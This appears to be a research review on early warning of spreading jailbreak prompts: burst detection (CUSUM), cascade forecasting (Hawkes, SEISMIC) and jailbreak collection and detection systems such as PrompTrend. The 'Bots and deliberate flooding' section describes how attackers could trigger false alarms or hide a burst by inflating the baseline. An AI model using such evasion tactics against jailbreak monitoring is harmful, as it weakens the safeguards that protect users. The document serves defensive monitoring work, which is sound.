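Kleinberg's model divides a record into quiet and burst periods. A live detector only has to decide each day, from the counts so far, whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians have largely solved this problem for a single stream of counts. Watching thousands of prompt families is harder. Hardly any of them will spread widely, so even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms.

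### The CUSUM rule

The standard live method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to E. S. Page, who devised it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, give the version for counts that follow a Poisson distribution:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀))

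Here x_t is the number of copies on day t, λ₀ is the baseline rate, and λ₁ is the burst rate the monitor is designed to detect. The score S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't make a later burst harder to detect.

The family in the burst-model example has a baseline of two copies a day. With λ₁ set to six, each copy adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score, and each day subtracts 4. If seven, nine and six copies arrive on three successive days, the score rises by 3.7, 5.9 and 2.6, reaching 3.7, 9.6 and 12.2.

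These steps match the two-state burst model's gains for the same counts to one decimal place. Both methods take the logarithm of how many times more likely a count is at the burst rate than at the baseline rate, and replacing the binomial distribution with a Poisson one barely changes the result when a family makes up a tiny share of a forum's posts. The threshold h also acts like the burst model's penalty for entering a burst. With h = 3.4, CUSUM raises its first alarm on the same day as the burst model with an entry penalty of 3.4.

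### Average run length

A detector's average run length is the average time until its first alarm when nothing has changed. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of e^h on CUSUM's average run length. The table applies this bound to the example family.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed average run length | Detects 7, 9, 6 on | Detects a steady six copies a day after | Detects a steady four copies a day after |
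|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 30 days | day 1 | 2 days | 9 days |
| 6.9 | about 1,000 days | day 2 | 3 days | 18 days |
| 11.5 | about 100,000 days | day 3 | 5 days | 30 days |

The guarantee is cautious. At h = 3.4, the actual average run length for this family is about 170 days.

For a sharp burst, increasing the guaranteed run length adds little delay. Each tenfold increase raises h by 2.3, which delays detection by about 0.9 days when copies arrive at six a day. If the counts are independent and the monitor has chosen the right rates, no other detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

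The monitor can estimate the baseline from past counts but has to guess the burst rate. Ward and colleagues warn that a detector loses power when the true rate is far from the guess. If the monitor sets λ₁ to four instead of six and keeps h at 6.9, a steady four copies a day sets off the alarm after nine days instead of 18. A steady six a day then sets it off after four days instead of three. A modest guess is therefore safer for a monitor who doesn't know how fast the next jailbreak will spread.

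Ward and colleagues avoid guessing the burst rate by running the rule for every possible rate at once. They designed their method for small satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts, and it needs about half the computation of the usual approach, which checks a few fixed lengths of time. A prompt monitor has far more computing power than a small satellite, so computation is no obstacle. But testing more burst rates makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to be somewhat higher.

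The guarantee also depends on copies arriving independently. If they arrive in pairs, the guaranteed run length falls from e^h to e^(h/2), so a threshold of 6.9 guarantees about 32 days instead of 1,000. Disease-surveillance software often allows for this clumping. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes the Farrington method as the usual choice of European public health institutes. The method estimates how much more the counts vary than a Poisson distribution predicts and raises its limit accordingly.

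### Why most alarms are false

An average run length of 1,000 days corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% a day. For one family, that is a false alarm about every three years. But a monitor who checks 5,000 families every day will get about five false alarms a day, or 150 in a 30-day month. If one real outbreak occurs each month and the detector catches 80% of them, it produces an average of 0.8 real alarms a month, so about one alarm in 190 is real.

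In disease surveillance, too, most alarms can be false even when a false alarm is unlikely in any given week. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports results from Peruvian naval sites between 2009 and 2011. At one site, the algorithms detected the only outbreak and raised no alarm in 97.4% of quiet periods, yet only 20% of their alarms were real. Three years of weekly checks include about 155 quiet weeks, so a false alarm in 2.6% of them produces about four false alarms alongside the one real alarm.

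*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* tested many detectors on simulated outbreaks and found none good enough for a large surveillance system. The methods that caught most outbreaks, including one based on CUSUM, raised so many false alarms that they could overwhelm investigators. Methods with few false alarms missed most outbreaks.

Setting an average run length for each family limits the number of false alarms, but not the share of alarms that are false. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove that no detector with a finite average run length can limit that share in every situation. If no family ever starts spreading, a false alarm will still come eventually, and anyone who acts on the first alarm will be acting on a false one.

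One proposal is to let the allowed error grow in proportion to how long the monitoring lasts. A monitor who expects to watch for 30 days, and accepts that 20% of reported alarms will be false on average, sets the limit at 0.2/30 per day. One procedure for meeting this limit also lowers the threshold for each prompt family when several families show strong evidence at once. This could help after a model release, when many old prompts may start circulating again together.

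### What filters would have to achieve

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor has to cut false alarms from 150 a month to 0.8, a factor of about 190, without losing any real ones. In theory, adding 5.2 to the threshold h cuts false alarms by that factor and delays detection of a burst of six copies a day by only two days. But if copies arrive in pairs, the same increase cuts false alarms only 14-fold. A higher threshold would also miss intense bursts that last a single day.

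Filters use other evidence to remove false alarms. Suppose the monitor ignores a burst until copies appear on two platforms, and this removes 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the real ones. That leaves 15 false alarms and 0.64 real ones a month. If the monitor also requires copies from five independent accounts, and this removes 80% of the remaining false alarms and 10% of the remaining real ones, about one alarm in six is real.

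The monitor can then test the prompt on the current model and drop the alarm if the prompt no longer works. If all the prompts behind real outbreaks still work, and a quarter of those behind false alarms do, about 43% of the remaining alarms are real. The system now catches 58% of outbreaks instead of 80%.

These removal rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for jailbreak prompts. The calculation also assumes that each filter removes the same share of alarms regardless of what the others have removed. A prompt that one person posts on three platforms under six names passes the first two filters.

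The platform filter also delays alarms. The average lag between platforms was 23 days in the 2023 data, so a monitor who waits for a prompt to reach a second platform could lose more lead time than the detector gained. Testing the prompt is a better first filter because it can start at once, and five tests a day is manageable if software runs them.

### Families too small to detect

A detector can also fail because it has too few prompts to count. Most prompt families in the 2023 data had only a few prompts, from about two accounts.

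Suppose such a family has a baseline of one copy every ten days, and the monitor is set to detect a tripling. Each copy adds 1.1 to the CUSUM score and each day subtracts 0.2. With h = 6.9, it takes at least seven copies to set off the alarm, even if they all arrive on the same day. With h = 3.4, four copies within four days are enough, but the guarantee then allows up to 167 false alarms a day across 5,000 families.

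In public health software, the improved Farrington method described in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* sets an alarm limit by default only if there have been more than five cases in the latest four time points. With daily counts, a family with eight copies spread evenly over 42 days would have at most one copy in any four days, so the method would never set a limit for it.

Small counts also make crude limits unreliable. A common limit is three standard deviations above the recent average, which for a normal distribution gives a false alarm about once in 740 checks. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) gives an example where small counts cause far more false alarms. If the past seven counts are two ones and five twos, the limit is 3.2, and counts from a Poisson distribution with the same average exceed it 9.5% of the time.

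A family shared by two accounts may still do harm, since thousands of people can read a single post. The monitor's best option is probably to test new prompts when they appear, without waiting for a burst. In the 2023 collection, a new family appeared only about once every three days, so testing each one would have been easy. Testing would be much harder for a monitor who collects thousands of families or can't tell new jailbreaks from harmless role-play.

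### Outside events and growth by sharing

A burst can start because people pass a prompt to each other, or because a model release or news story sends many people looking for one at once. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, looked for ways to tell the two apart using eight months of view counts for nearly 5 million YouTube videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or only random variation. The other 500,000 or so had bursts, which Crane and Sornette sorted by the share of each video's views that fell on its busiest day.

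They expected each group to match a different cause. In their model, every view may lead to further views, and the delay before people respond varies widely. After a peak, views fall roughly in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak. The more people pass a video on, the lower p is.

| Share of views on the busiest day | Cause in the model | Typical p | Views on day 10, compared with day 1 |
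|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Outside event, little sharing | 1.4 | 4% |
| 20–80% | Outside event, then sharing | 0.6 | 25% |
| 20% or less | Growth by sharing | 0.2 | 63% |

The difference in p only modestly supports the model, since a burst with most of its views on one day has to fall quickly afterwards. Growth in views before the peak is a better test. As the model predicts, views of videos in the sharing group had grown substantially by then, while those in the other two groups had barely risen.

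Growth before the peak is also the only one of these signs that a monitor can use in time, since the others require waiting until the burst is over. Daily counts of 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 suggest sharing, while 2, 2, 2, 2 and 20 suggest an outside event. This helps with early warning, because bursts that spread by sharing build up gradually.

*Self-organization on social media* applies the idea to two years of Japanese tweets and looks for a sign that appears before a burst begins. For each keyword, it compares how much the count fluctuated in the preceding quiet period with the type of burst that followed. Larger fluctuations tended to come before outside-driven bursts. In random pairs of one outside-driven and one sharing-driven burst, the outside-driven burst followed the period with larger fluctuations about 85% of the time on average.

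But the researchers inferred the causes from the bursts' size and shape, without checking them against a list of events. The 85% therefore measures how well fluctuations predict a burst's shape, which may not reveal its true cause. The researchers also found that the two causes often mix, because people retweet news of outside events.

Bursts of jailbreak prompts probably have the same mixture of causes, so a monitor shouldn't dismiss a burst just because a news story started it. The middle group in the YouTube data is the worrying one, because an outside event brings the first viewers and sharing brings many more. A monitor can compare bursts with a calendar of model releases and major news stories, then watch whether one family of prompts keeps spreading after the others have returned to normal.

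Attention can also raise the counts without raising use. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* gives an example from Germany, where reported infections with campylobacter, a gut bacterium, rose during a large *E. coli* outbreak in 2011. Doctors were probably finding more cases because they were testing more patients for gut infections, not because campylobacter had become more common. A news story about jailbreaks could similarly lead people to repost old prompts that no longer work.

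### Bots and deliberate flooding

Anyone who knows how a detector works can trigger false alarms. With a baseline of two copies a day, λ₁ = 6 and h = 6.9, ten posts in one day are enough. Someone with a few bots could make 500 posts a day and cause 50 false alarms, leaving the monitor little time for real ones.

A slower attack hides a burst by raising the monitor's estimate of the baseline. If bots add eight copies a day for several weeks, the estimate rises from two copies a day to ten. If the bots then stop and real copying triples from two a day to six, the count looks unusually low.

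Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) note in *Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions for Burst Detection in High-Speed Multigraph Streams* that much work on burst detection ignores bots. If a detector counted accounts instead of posts, an attacker would need ten accounts to set off an alarm that ten posts from one account could otherwise trigger. Other detectors use the links between people, which are harder to fake.

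Takahashi, Tomioka and Yamanishi (2011), in *Discovering Emerging Topics in Social Streams via Link Anomaly Detection*, modelled how often each Twitter user mentioned others, and whom. Their detector raises an alarm when many users begin to mention people in unusual ways. They compared it with keyword-based detection on four topics, each involving between 47 and 200 users. It raised the alarm about eight hours earlier than the keyword method for a NASA announcement and nearly three hours earlier for a controversy about a BBC show, but about eight hours later for a leaked video. For a dispute about job hunting, it was two minutes earlier than one keyword method and five minutes later than another.

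The keywords worked best when everyone used the same word from the start. Copies of a jailbreak prompt similarly share text that identifies their family, so counting copies would probably be at least as fast. The test included only users whom people had already linked to each topic, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise among ordinary users.

Guille and Favre (2015), in *Event detection, tracking and visualization in Twitter*, tested a simpler method that counts only tweets that mention another user. They used 1.4 million English tweets and 2.1 million French ones, and two people judged the top 40 events from each method. The mention filter raised the number of significant events from 25 to 31 in English and from 29 to 33 in French. Without it, most of the insignificant events came from spam. But Guille and Favre analysed complete records, and their judges looked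 for events that the press might cover, which a spreading jailbreak often isn't.

In 2014, Zhao and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for triangles, such as three people who all message each other. Friends of friends often know each other, so real conversations form many triangles, while a bot that picks its targets at random forms few. In e-mails from the energy company Enron, the weekly number of triangles rose and fell with the number of messages (correlation 0.8). When the researchers added 10,000 simulated spam messages to one week, about four times the average week's e-mail, the pattern of triangles barely changed.

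They also ran the detector on tweets by 66,589 users around the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Its measure jumped on 28 September, when the protests broke out, and peaked on 19 October during clashes in the Mong Kok district.

These results show that the method resists careless spammers. An attacker who knows how it works could have bots follow and message each other to create as many triangles as needed. Some of the simulated spammers targeted pairs of friends, but none worked together in this way.

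Mentions and triangles are also hard to use where people share jailbreak prompts. Someone who pastes a prompt into a new forum thread may mention nobody, so a filter that requires mentions would discard a genuine copy. Many forums have no public record of who follows whom. On such sites, a monitor can still count distinct accounts, give less weight to new ones, and check whether other people reply to the posts.

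## Forecasting growth from the first reposts

A burst alarm shows that copies of a prompt are arriving unusually fast, but not whether the prompt family will stop at 20 copies or reach 2,000. A monitor who gets ten alarms and has time to test only three prompts needs a forecast to choose which three. Cascade models forecast growth by using the first few reposts to estimate how many more each post is likely to cause.

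### The Hawkes process

Kleinberg's model and CUSUM both assume that one copy has no effect on when the next arrives. The Hawkes process, which dates from 1971, drops this assumption. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, give the rate of new posts at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of outside arrivals, meaning posts by people who didn't get the text from an earlier post in the record. The sum runs over all earlier posts, and φ(t − tᵢ) is how much a post made at time tᵢ adds to the rate at time t. This contribution usually fades as the post ages. If φ(x) = 0.4e^(−0.5x), with x in days, a new post adds 0.4 posts a day at first and about 0.15 a day after two days.

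The area under φ is the branching factor n, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in this example. One post directly causes 0.8 further posts on average, those cause 0.64 more, and so on. If n is below 1, the average number of posts that descend from one seed, counting the seed, is:

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

The average cascade has 5 posts at n = 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. A monitor who estimates n as 0.95 when it is actually 0.9 therefore forecasts twice the average number of posts.

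Few prompt families supply enough data to avoid such an error. Even if the monitor knows who copied whom, 50 posts that have finished attracting copies are too few. If n is 0.9, the expected total is 45 direct copies, but chance typically moves it by six or seven either way. The estimate of n can therefore easily be as low as 0.77 or as high as 1.03. An estimate of 0.77 gives a forecast of about four posts per seed, while 1.03 gives none, because the series has no finite sum when n is 1 or more.

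Even an exact value of n gives only the average cascade size. If the number of direct copies follows a Poisson distribution with n = 0.8, about 45% of seeds attract no copies, and the standard deviation of cascade size is 10 posts, twice the average.

The branching factor also affects the baseline rate. A family that averages two copies a day might have 0.4 outside arrivals a day and a branching factor of 0.8, since 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. If the factor rises to 0.9, the average doubles to four a day with no change in outside arrivals.

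*SIR-Hawkes* (2017) reports branching factors for cascades in three Twitter datasets. In two of them, the most common values were around 0.2, with a long tail of higher values. The third, which covers tweets about YouTube videos, had a second peak near 1.5. The model accounts for a limited pool of people, so a cascade can start with a branching factor above 1 and still end. At 0.2, a cascade averages only 1.25 posts, including the seed. A monitor needs to catch the rare cascades in the tail, where forecasts are least reliable.

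### SEISMIC

*SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) adapted the Hawkes process to forecast the total number of retweets a tweet will get. Its four-step model uses only the times of the retweets so far and the follower counts of the people who posted them.

1. Add up the followers of everyone who has posted the tweet, including the original poster. Call the total N.
2. Estimate how much of that audience has had time to react. Zhao and colleagues measured reaction times on 15 tweets from accounts with huge followings, where nearly all retweets came directly from followers. The rate was flat for five minutes and then fell in proportion to 1/s^1.24, where s is the time since the follower received the tweet. On this curve, about a fifth of retweets come within five minutes and a little over half within an hour. Weighting each poster's followers by the share of the curve that has passed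 gives the effective audience, E.
3. Divide the retweets so far, R, by E to get the infectiousness p, the chance that a follower retweets.
4. Forecast the final count, where m is the average number of followers per poster:

final count = R + p(N − E)/(1 − pm)

The numerator is the number of retweets still to come from people who already have the tweet. Dividing by 1 − pm adds the retweets that those will cause in turn, so pm is the branching factor.

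SEISMIC estimates p from the second half of the tweet's life so far and gives the newest retweets the most weight, so p can change as the tweet goes stale. An estimate from the whole life of a finished cascade would put pm close to 1 for almost every tweet, whether it had spread quickly or slowly.

Suppose a tweet has 100 retweets after an hour, N is 100,000, E is 50,000 and m is 400. Then p is 0.002, the branching factor is 0.8, and the forecast is 100 + 100/0.2 = 600 retweets. If the estimate of p is 10% too high, the forecast rises to 1,017.

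Zhao and colleagues make the forecast steadier with two corrections. They multiply the predicted number of future retweets by a staleness factor, which is 0.56 after one hour. They also reduce m to 20 for every tweet, because many people follow several of the posters. With both corrections, the forecast in the example drops from 600 to about 160.

SEISMIC was tested on tweets from October 2011 that had at least 50 retweets. Its settings were chosen on one week of tweets, and it then forecast the final retweet counts of tweets from the next eight days. The median error was 25% of the final count for forecasts made ten minutes after a tweet was posted, and 15% for those made after an hour. A quarter of the one-hour forecasts were off by more than 30%, and one in 20 by more than 62%. The 50-retweet minimum matters for jailbreaks because most prompt families never come close to that size.

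For a monitor deciding what to check first, the order of the forecasts matters more than their exact values. After ten minutes, SEISMIC's list of the 500 most promising tweets included 78 of the 100 that ended up with the most retweets.

SEISMIC gives no finite forecast while pm is 1 or more. Only 1.3% of tweets were in this state after an hour, but they can be important. A tweet about Muammar Gaddafi's death had no forecast for its first 70 minutes and became the fifth most retweeted in the test. A monitor should treat this kind of missing forecast as a reason to check the post at once.

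In *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016), Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie later found that a predictor using basic facts about the posters and simple summaries of the retweet times beat SEISMIC after ten minutes. Adding estimates from a Hawkes process improved the predictor further.

They also give an example to show that a size forecast leaves out speed. Two tweets announced the death of the actor who played Mr Spock. One got 224 retweets over two and a half hours, and the other got 219 in 12 minutes. A forecast of 220 made after ten minutes would have been accurate for both but would have given almost no lead time for the second.

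### Will a cascade double?

Almost all cascades are small, so a forecaster who always predicts a small one is usually right but misses every large one. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, avoided this problem by asking whether a cascade that has reached k reposts will reach the median final size of all cascades that got that far. About half do, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

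The share of cascades that reach a given size is roughly proportional to 1/size, so about half of those that reach size k also reach 2k. The median final size for cascades that reach k is therefore about 2k, and the task is to predict whether a cascade will double.

The data covered 150,572 public photos that people and organisations uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. Each photo had at least five reposts within 28 days, and together they had 9.2 million. Cheng and colleagues used the first five reposts to predict whether a photo would reach ten. The table shows how accurate each group of features was on its own.

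| Features | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gaps between reposts, views per unit of time | 78.0% |
| People who reposted | Numbers of friends and fans, recent activity | 73.0% |
| Structure | Depth of the tree, links between reposters | 67.1% |
| Original poster | Number of followers, person or organisation | 63.7% |
| Content | Subject of the photo, words in the caption | 55.8% |
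| All together | | 79.5% |

Timing features alone predicted growth almost as well as all the features combined, which is encouraging because post times are most of what a prompt monitor has. But the timing features also include how quickly people viewed the photo, and outsiders can't see view times for prompts. The best single feature, the average time between the later reposts among the first five, needs only post times and was right 73% of the time.

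Accuracy also depended on who started the cascade. Brands, celebrities and other organisations with Facebook pages started 81% of the cascades. Accuracy was above 80% for these and slightly under 70% for cascades that ordinary users started. Most people who share jailbreak prompts are more like the ordinary users.

A cascade that has grown from five reposts to ten is also still far from wide use. If half of all cascades double at each stage, one in 16 of those with five reposts reaches 80. If 80% of predicted doublings happen, and the prediction carries no information about later growth, a cascade predicted to double from five reposts has a one in ten chance of reaching 80. The monitor can repeat the prediction at 10, 20 and 40 reposts, and Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose as cascades grew.

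### Predictors from 2025 and 2026

The newest predictors use more kinds of data and much larger models, with modest gains. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) represent each cascade as a table row, with columns for the poster's profile, the text, any images and the early reposts. A model pre-trained on millions of artificial tables compares the row with those of past cascades, while a second network analyses the timing of the reposts.

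Zhu and colleagues tested this method on Twitter after one and three hours, and on the Chinese network Weibo after 30 minutes and one hour. Its squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 2–13% lower than that of the best rival in each test. It was 15–29% lower than that of a small neural network using hand-built features, which is the general approach of Cheng and colleagues.

These forecasts are still rough. If the reported errors use base-2 logarithms, as the training objective does, a typical one-hour forecast was off by a factor of about 2.2 on Twitter and 2.8 on Weibo. These errors aren't comparable with SEISMIC's 15%, which is a share of the final count, including retweets that have already arrived. Zhu and colleagues score only the reposts still to come.

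Language models haven't greatly improved these forecasts either. *AutoCas* (2025) builds its predictor on one. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, its error on Twitter after one hour was almost exactly the same as the small neural network's, though it did better in the other three tests.

*Before It's Too Late* (Tian, Booth and Bailo, 2025) reports an average improvement of 4.72% over the previous best in forecasting likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions to misinformation. The gain is small, but the model's input suits a prompt monitor better because it consists of totals for successive time intervals, the kind of counts a monitor buys from a platform. The model can forecast from the first 15–30 minutes of a single post. It can also use 3–10 days of data to forecast engagement with an opinion up to 28 days ahead, which is closer to following a prompt family over many posts.

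Many published results may be too optimistic. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Leakage to Fidelity* that most studies split cascades at random into training and test sets, so a predictor can learn from events that happened after the ones it has to forecast. When Peng and colleagues trained predictors only on earlier periods, one leading method's error on citations of physics papers rose by 151%.

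The rankings also changed when the data was in time order. Peng and colleagues' own lightweight model came first on all four datasets, though it won by only about 2% on Twitter. The same concern applies to the 79.5% from Facebook, because Cheng and colleagues used cross-validation within a single month of photos. SEISMIC's test is closer to a monitor's situation because the test tweets came later than the training tweets.

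### Posts that cause posts elsewhere

A Hawkes process can cover several platforms at once if each has its own outside arrivals and posts on one can cause posts on another. The rate on platform k is:

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σⱼ Σᵢ Wⱼₖ g(t − tⱼᵢ)

The sums run over every platform j and every earlier post i on it. The matrix entry Wⱼₖ is the average number of posts on platform k that one post on platform j directly causes, and g describes how those posts are spread over time. Here is an invented matrix for Discord and Reddit:

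| A post on | Directly causes on Discord | Directly causes on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reddit | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose each Discord post leads to an average of 0.5 more posts on Discord and 0.5 on Reddit, while each Reddit post leads to 0.1 on Discord and 0.5 on Reddit. If a new prompt starts on Discord, let a be the average number of Discord posts that result, counting the first, and b the average number of Reddit posts. Then a = 1 + 0.5a + 0.1b and b = 0.5a + 0.5b, so both equal 2.5 and the average total is five. If the prompt starts on Reddit, the averages are 0.5 on Discord and 2.5 on Reddit, or three in total. A new prompt on Discord is therefore more urgent to check, even though both platforms have the same internal branching factor.

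Links between platforms can also sustain a cascade that neither platform could sustain alone. If a Reddit post caused 0.5 Discord posts instead of 0.1, every post would cause one further post on average, and the model would give no finite forecast. Someone monitoring only one platform would still measure a branching factor of 0.5 and expect two posts per seed.

Zannettou and colleagues used such a model in *The Web Centipede* (2017) to estimate how fringe communities influence larger ones. They tracked news links posted on Twitter, 4chan's politics board /pol/, and six Reddit forums, including The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. They classified the news sites as mainstream or "alternative", such as Infowars, and fitted a separate matrix for each link.

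The share of community B's posts caused by community A is estimated by multiplying the matrix entry from A to B by the number of posts in A, then dividing by the number in B. For alternative news, the average entry from The_Donald to Twitter was 0.08. With 7,797 posts on The_Donald and 23,172 on Twitter, this gives about 2.7%. The share for /pol/ was about 2%. Together, the two communities caused an estimated 4.7% of the alternative news links on Twitter and 6% of the mainstream ones, counting only links that appeared on Twitter, /pol/ and at least one of the Reddit forums.

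These shares include only direct effects. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018), a study of meme images, also traced indirect ones. It divided responsibility for each image post between outside arrivals and earlier posts, according to how much each was adding to the posting rate at that moment, and then traced that responsibility back through the earlier posts. If a meme went from /pol/ to Reddit and then to Twitter, /pol/ received some of the credit for the tweets.

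/pol/ was the largest outside influence on Reddit, The_Donald and the social network Gab, largely because its users posted so many memes. The model attributed only about four posts elsewhere to every 100 memes on /pol/, compared with about 46 for every 100 on The_Donald. If jailbreak prompts showed a similar pattern, it would make sense to collect posts from both kinds of community but check new posts from communities like The_Donald sooner.

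*Soros, Child Sacrifices, and 5G* (2021) applies the method to conspiracy claims. These claims resemble copied prompts more closely than links or images do, because people can reword them.

### What still works for jailbreak prompts

Copying and pasting leaves no repost link, so the monitor usually has only the posting times and can't reconstruct the repost tree. It can still estimate the branching factor by fitting a Hawkes process, which uses how closely posts follow one another.

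But posts can also cluster for other reasons. If 30 people independently post the same old prompt on the day of a model release, the fit may count their posts as copies of each other and overestimate the branching factor. The size of bursts driven by outside events is also hard to predict. *Self-organization on social media* fitted power laws to burst sizes for thousands of keywords. The fitted distributions had a finite average for bursts that spread by sharing, but about half of those for bursts driven by outside events did not.

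SEISMIC needs follower counts, which chat servers don't show. Audience sizes also vary widely, since one Discord server may have 100 members and another 100,000. If every poster reached the same number of people, the monitor could estimate the branching factor, pm, from post times alone, because doubling the audience would halve p and leave pm unchanged. Member counts could stand in for follower counts, though many members never read the channel where the prompt appears. The resulting estimate might still help to rank families, but a forecast of exactly 600 copies would be very unreliable.

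The reaction-time curve would also need replacing. *The Web Centipede* allows a post to cause others only within the next 12 hours, and its results changed little with limits between six and 48 hours. Prompts in the 2023 data took weeks on average to move between platforms, so a model with a 12-hour limit would treat almost all of those moves as outside arrivals. A limit of several weeks would include them, but the model would also link many posts that only coincided.

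Platforms that the monitor can't see cause a similar error. In the Discord and Reddit example, half of the Reddit posts that descend from a Discord seed come directly from Discord. A monitor who sees only Reddit would count each of these as a new start and underestimate how well the prompt is spreading. An unseen platform can also make one visible platform appear to influence another. If a private group supplies a prompt to Reddit in the morning and to X in the afternoon, the fit may show Reddit influencing X. Zannettou and colleagues argue that outside arrivals absorb the influence of unseen platforms, so that the matrix entries reflect only the platforms in the model, but this isn't guaranteed.

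The matrix is even harder to estimate for small families. *The Web Centipede* fits a 64-entry matrix to each of 7,725 links, using about 155,000 posts in total, or about 20 per link. Individual entries must therefore depend heavily on the assumptions built into the fit, and averages over thousands of links are much more reliable. The 2023 collection had only 131 prompt families, so a monitor would have to fit one matrix to all of them. That matrix could show where prompts usually come from and which communities to watch, but not the route of a particular prompt.

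For a single prompt family, the most usable forecast is whether it will soon double in size. This requires only the time of each copy, not where it came from, provided that the monitor has grouped the copies correctly. The Facebook results suggest an accuracy of perhaps 70%, but they are for photos, which spread with one click, and the accuracy for prompts is unknown.

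## How much warning monitoring has given

A search found no studies that ran a burst detector or cascade model on jailbreak sharing and measured its lead time. Researchers have measured delays and forecasting errors on other material, such as retweets, photos and news links. Existing work on jailbreaks includes a system that collects prompts from online communities and detectors that examine the prompts people send to a model. The closest tests of early warning come from computer security, where researchers have used Twitter to predict which software flaws attackers will exploit.

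### PrompTrend

Gasmi and colleagues collected prompts with PrompTrend from January to May 2025. The system checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums every hour. It scored posts against a list of 127 terms, then used a language model to check whether those that passed were relevant and potentially harmful. This produced 352 candidates, which the researchers cut to 198 distinct prompts, none of them from X.

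Hourly checks delay the collection of a post by at most about an hour, so collection need not slow a warning much. The filters' performance is harder to judge. Gasmi and colleagues report that the filters cut about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 unique jailbreaks and similar attacks, but they don't explain how these figures fit with only 352 candidates in five months.

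PrompTrend's design includes a risk score from 0 to 100. Harm and sophistication each make up 20% of the score, and community adoption, success on different models, persistence after patches and speed of spread each make up 15%. Speed can therefore add at most 15 points. The score that Gasmi and colleagues used in their results is the average of harm, sophistication and adoption, and doesn't include speed.

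The adoption score measures engagement with the posts, so it rises only after a prompt has begun to spread. Suppose a new prompt scores 90 for harm, 60 for sophistication and 0 for adoption. Its average is 50, or moderate risk. If adoption reaches 60 a week later, the average rises to 70, or high risk, and a monitor who waited for that rating would have lost a week of warning.

The score's reported accuracy of 78% measures how well it sorts prompts into low and moderate risk, not how well it predicts their spread. In tests, moderate-risk prompts worked 16.9% of the time and low-risk ones 11.3%. The researchers moved the boundaries between the groups after finding that the highest-scoring prompts worked less often than those just below them, so the accuracy may be lower on new prompts.

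Gasmi and colleagues include a diagram of a hypothetical jailbreak spreading from forums through GitHub, Discord and Twitter to Reddit. They planned to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days but left this for later work. Their published data is a snapshot, so it can't show how far ahead of wide use the system found any of the 198 prompts.

### Detecting jailbreaks in use

Piet and colleagues studied whether a detector that checks prompts before they reach a model can keep up as jailbreaks change. Their data covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

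They then tried weekly self-training. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it as if all its labels were correct. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, which was as good as retraining on human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. It did less well when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month.

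These results are weaker evidence about how jailbreaks spread, because Piet and colleagues simulated each prompt's popularity from votes on JailbreakChat. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random from a pool of 76. On average, they simulated novices, who favour prompts with many votes, in half the draws, and experienced users, who favour prompts that are gaining votes quickly, in the other half. If one prompt has 300 net votes and gains one a day, and another has 100 and gains three a day, a simulated novice picks the first 75% of the time and a simulated experienced user picks the second 75% of the time.

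Attaching different harmful requests to the same exploits produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average. The detector's catch rate is therefore high partly because it recognises texts it has already seen.

The simulation also leaves out the period that matters most for early warning. Piet and colleagues treated the day on which each prompt had the most net votes as the day it first appeared, and ignored all earlier votes. This simplification is reasonable for testing a filter, but if a prompt went online on 1 April and peaked on 20 April, the data contains nothing from the 19 days in which a burst detector could have given a warning.

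The Internet Archive's snapshots of JailbreakChat still contain the earlier votes. Piet and colleagues used 188 snapshots, spread unevenly over ten months. Someone could use these snapshots to check whether a prompt's first votes predict its later popularity, but the test would be small, and votes are only a rough sign of use.

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, called active monitoring, to find jailbreaks that don't resemble any earlier ones. It works in three steps.

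1. Keep only the prompts that drew a harmful response from the model.
2. Use a language model to separate the exploit from the harmful request.
3. Attach the exploit to ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and flag it if the responses cover at least five types.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, and 81.5% of all attempts, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. On two kinds of machine-generated attack that neither it nor the self-trained detector had seen, active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that produced harmful responses, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

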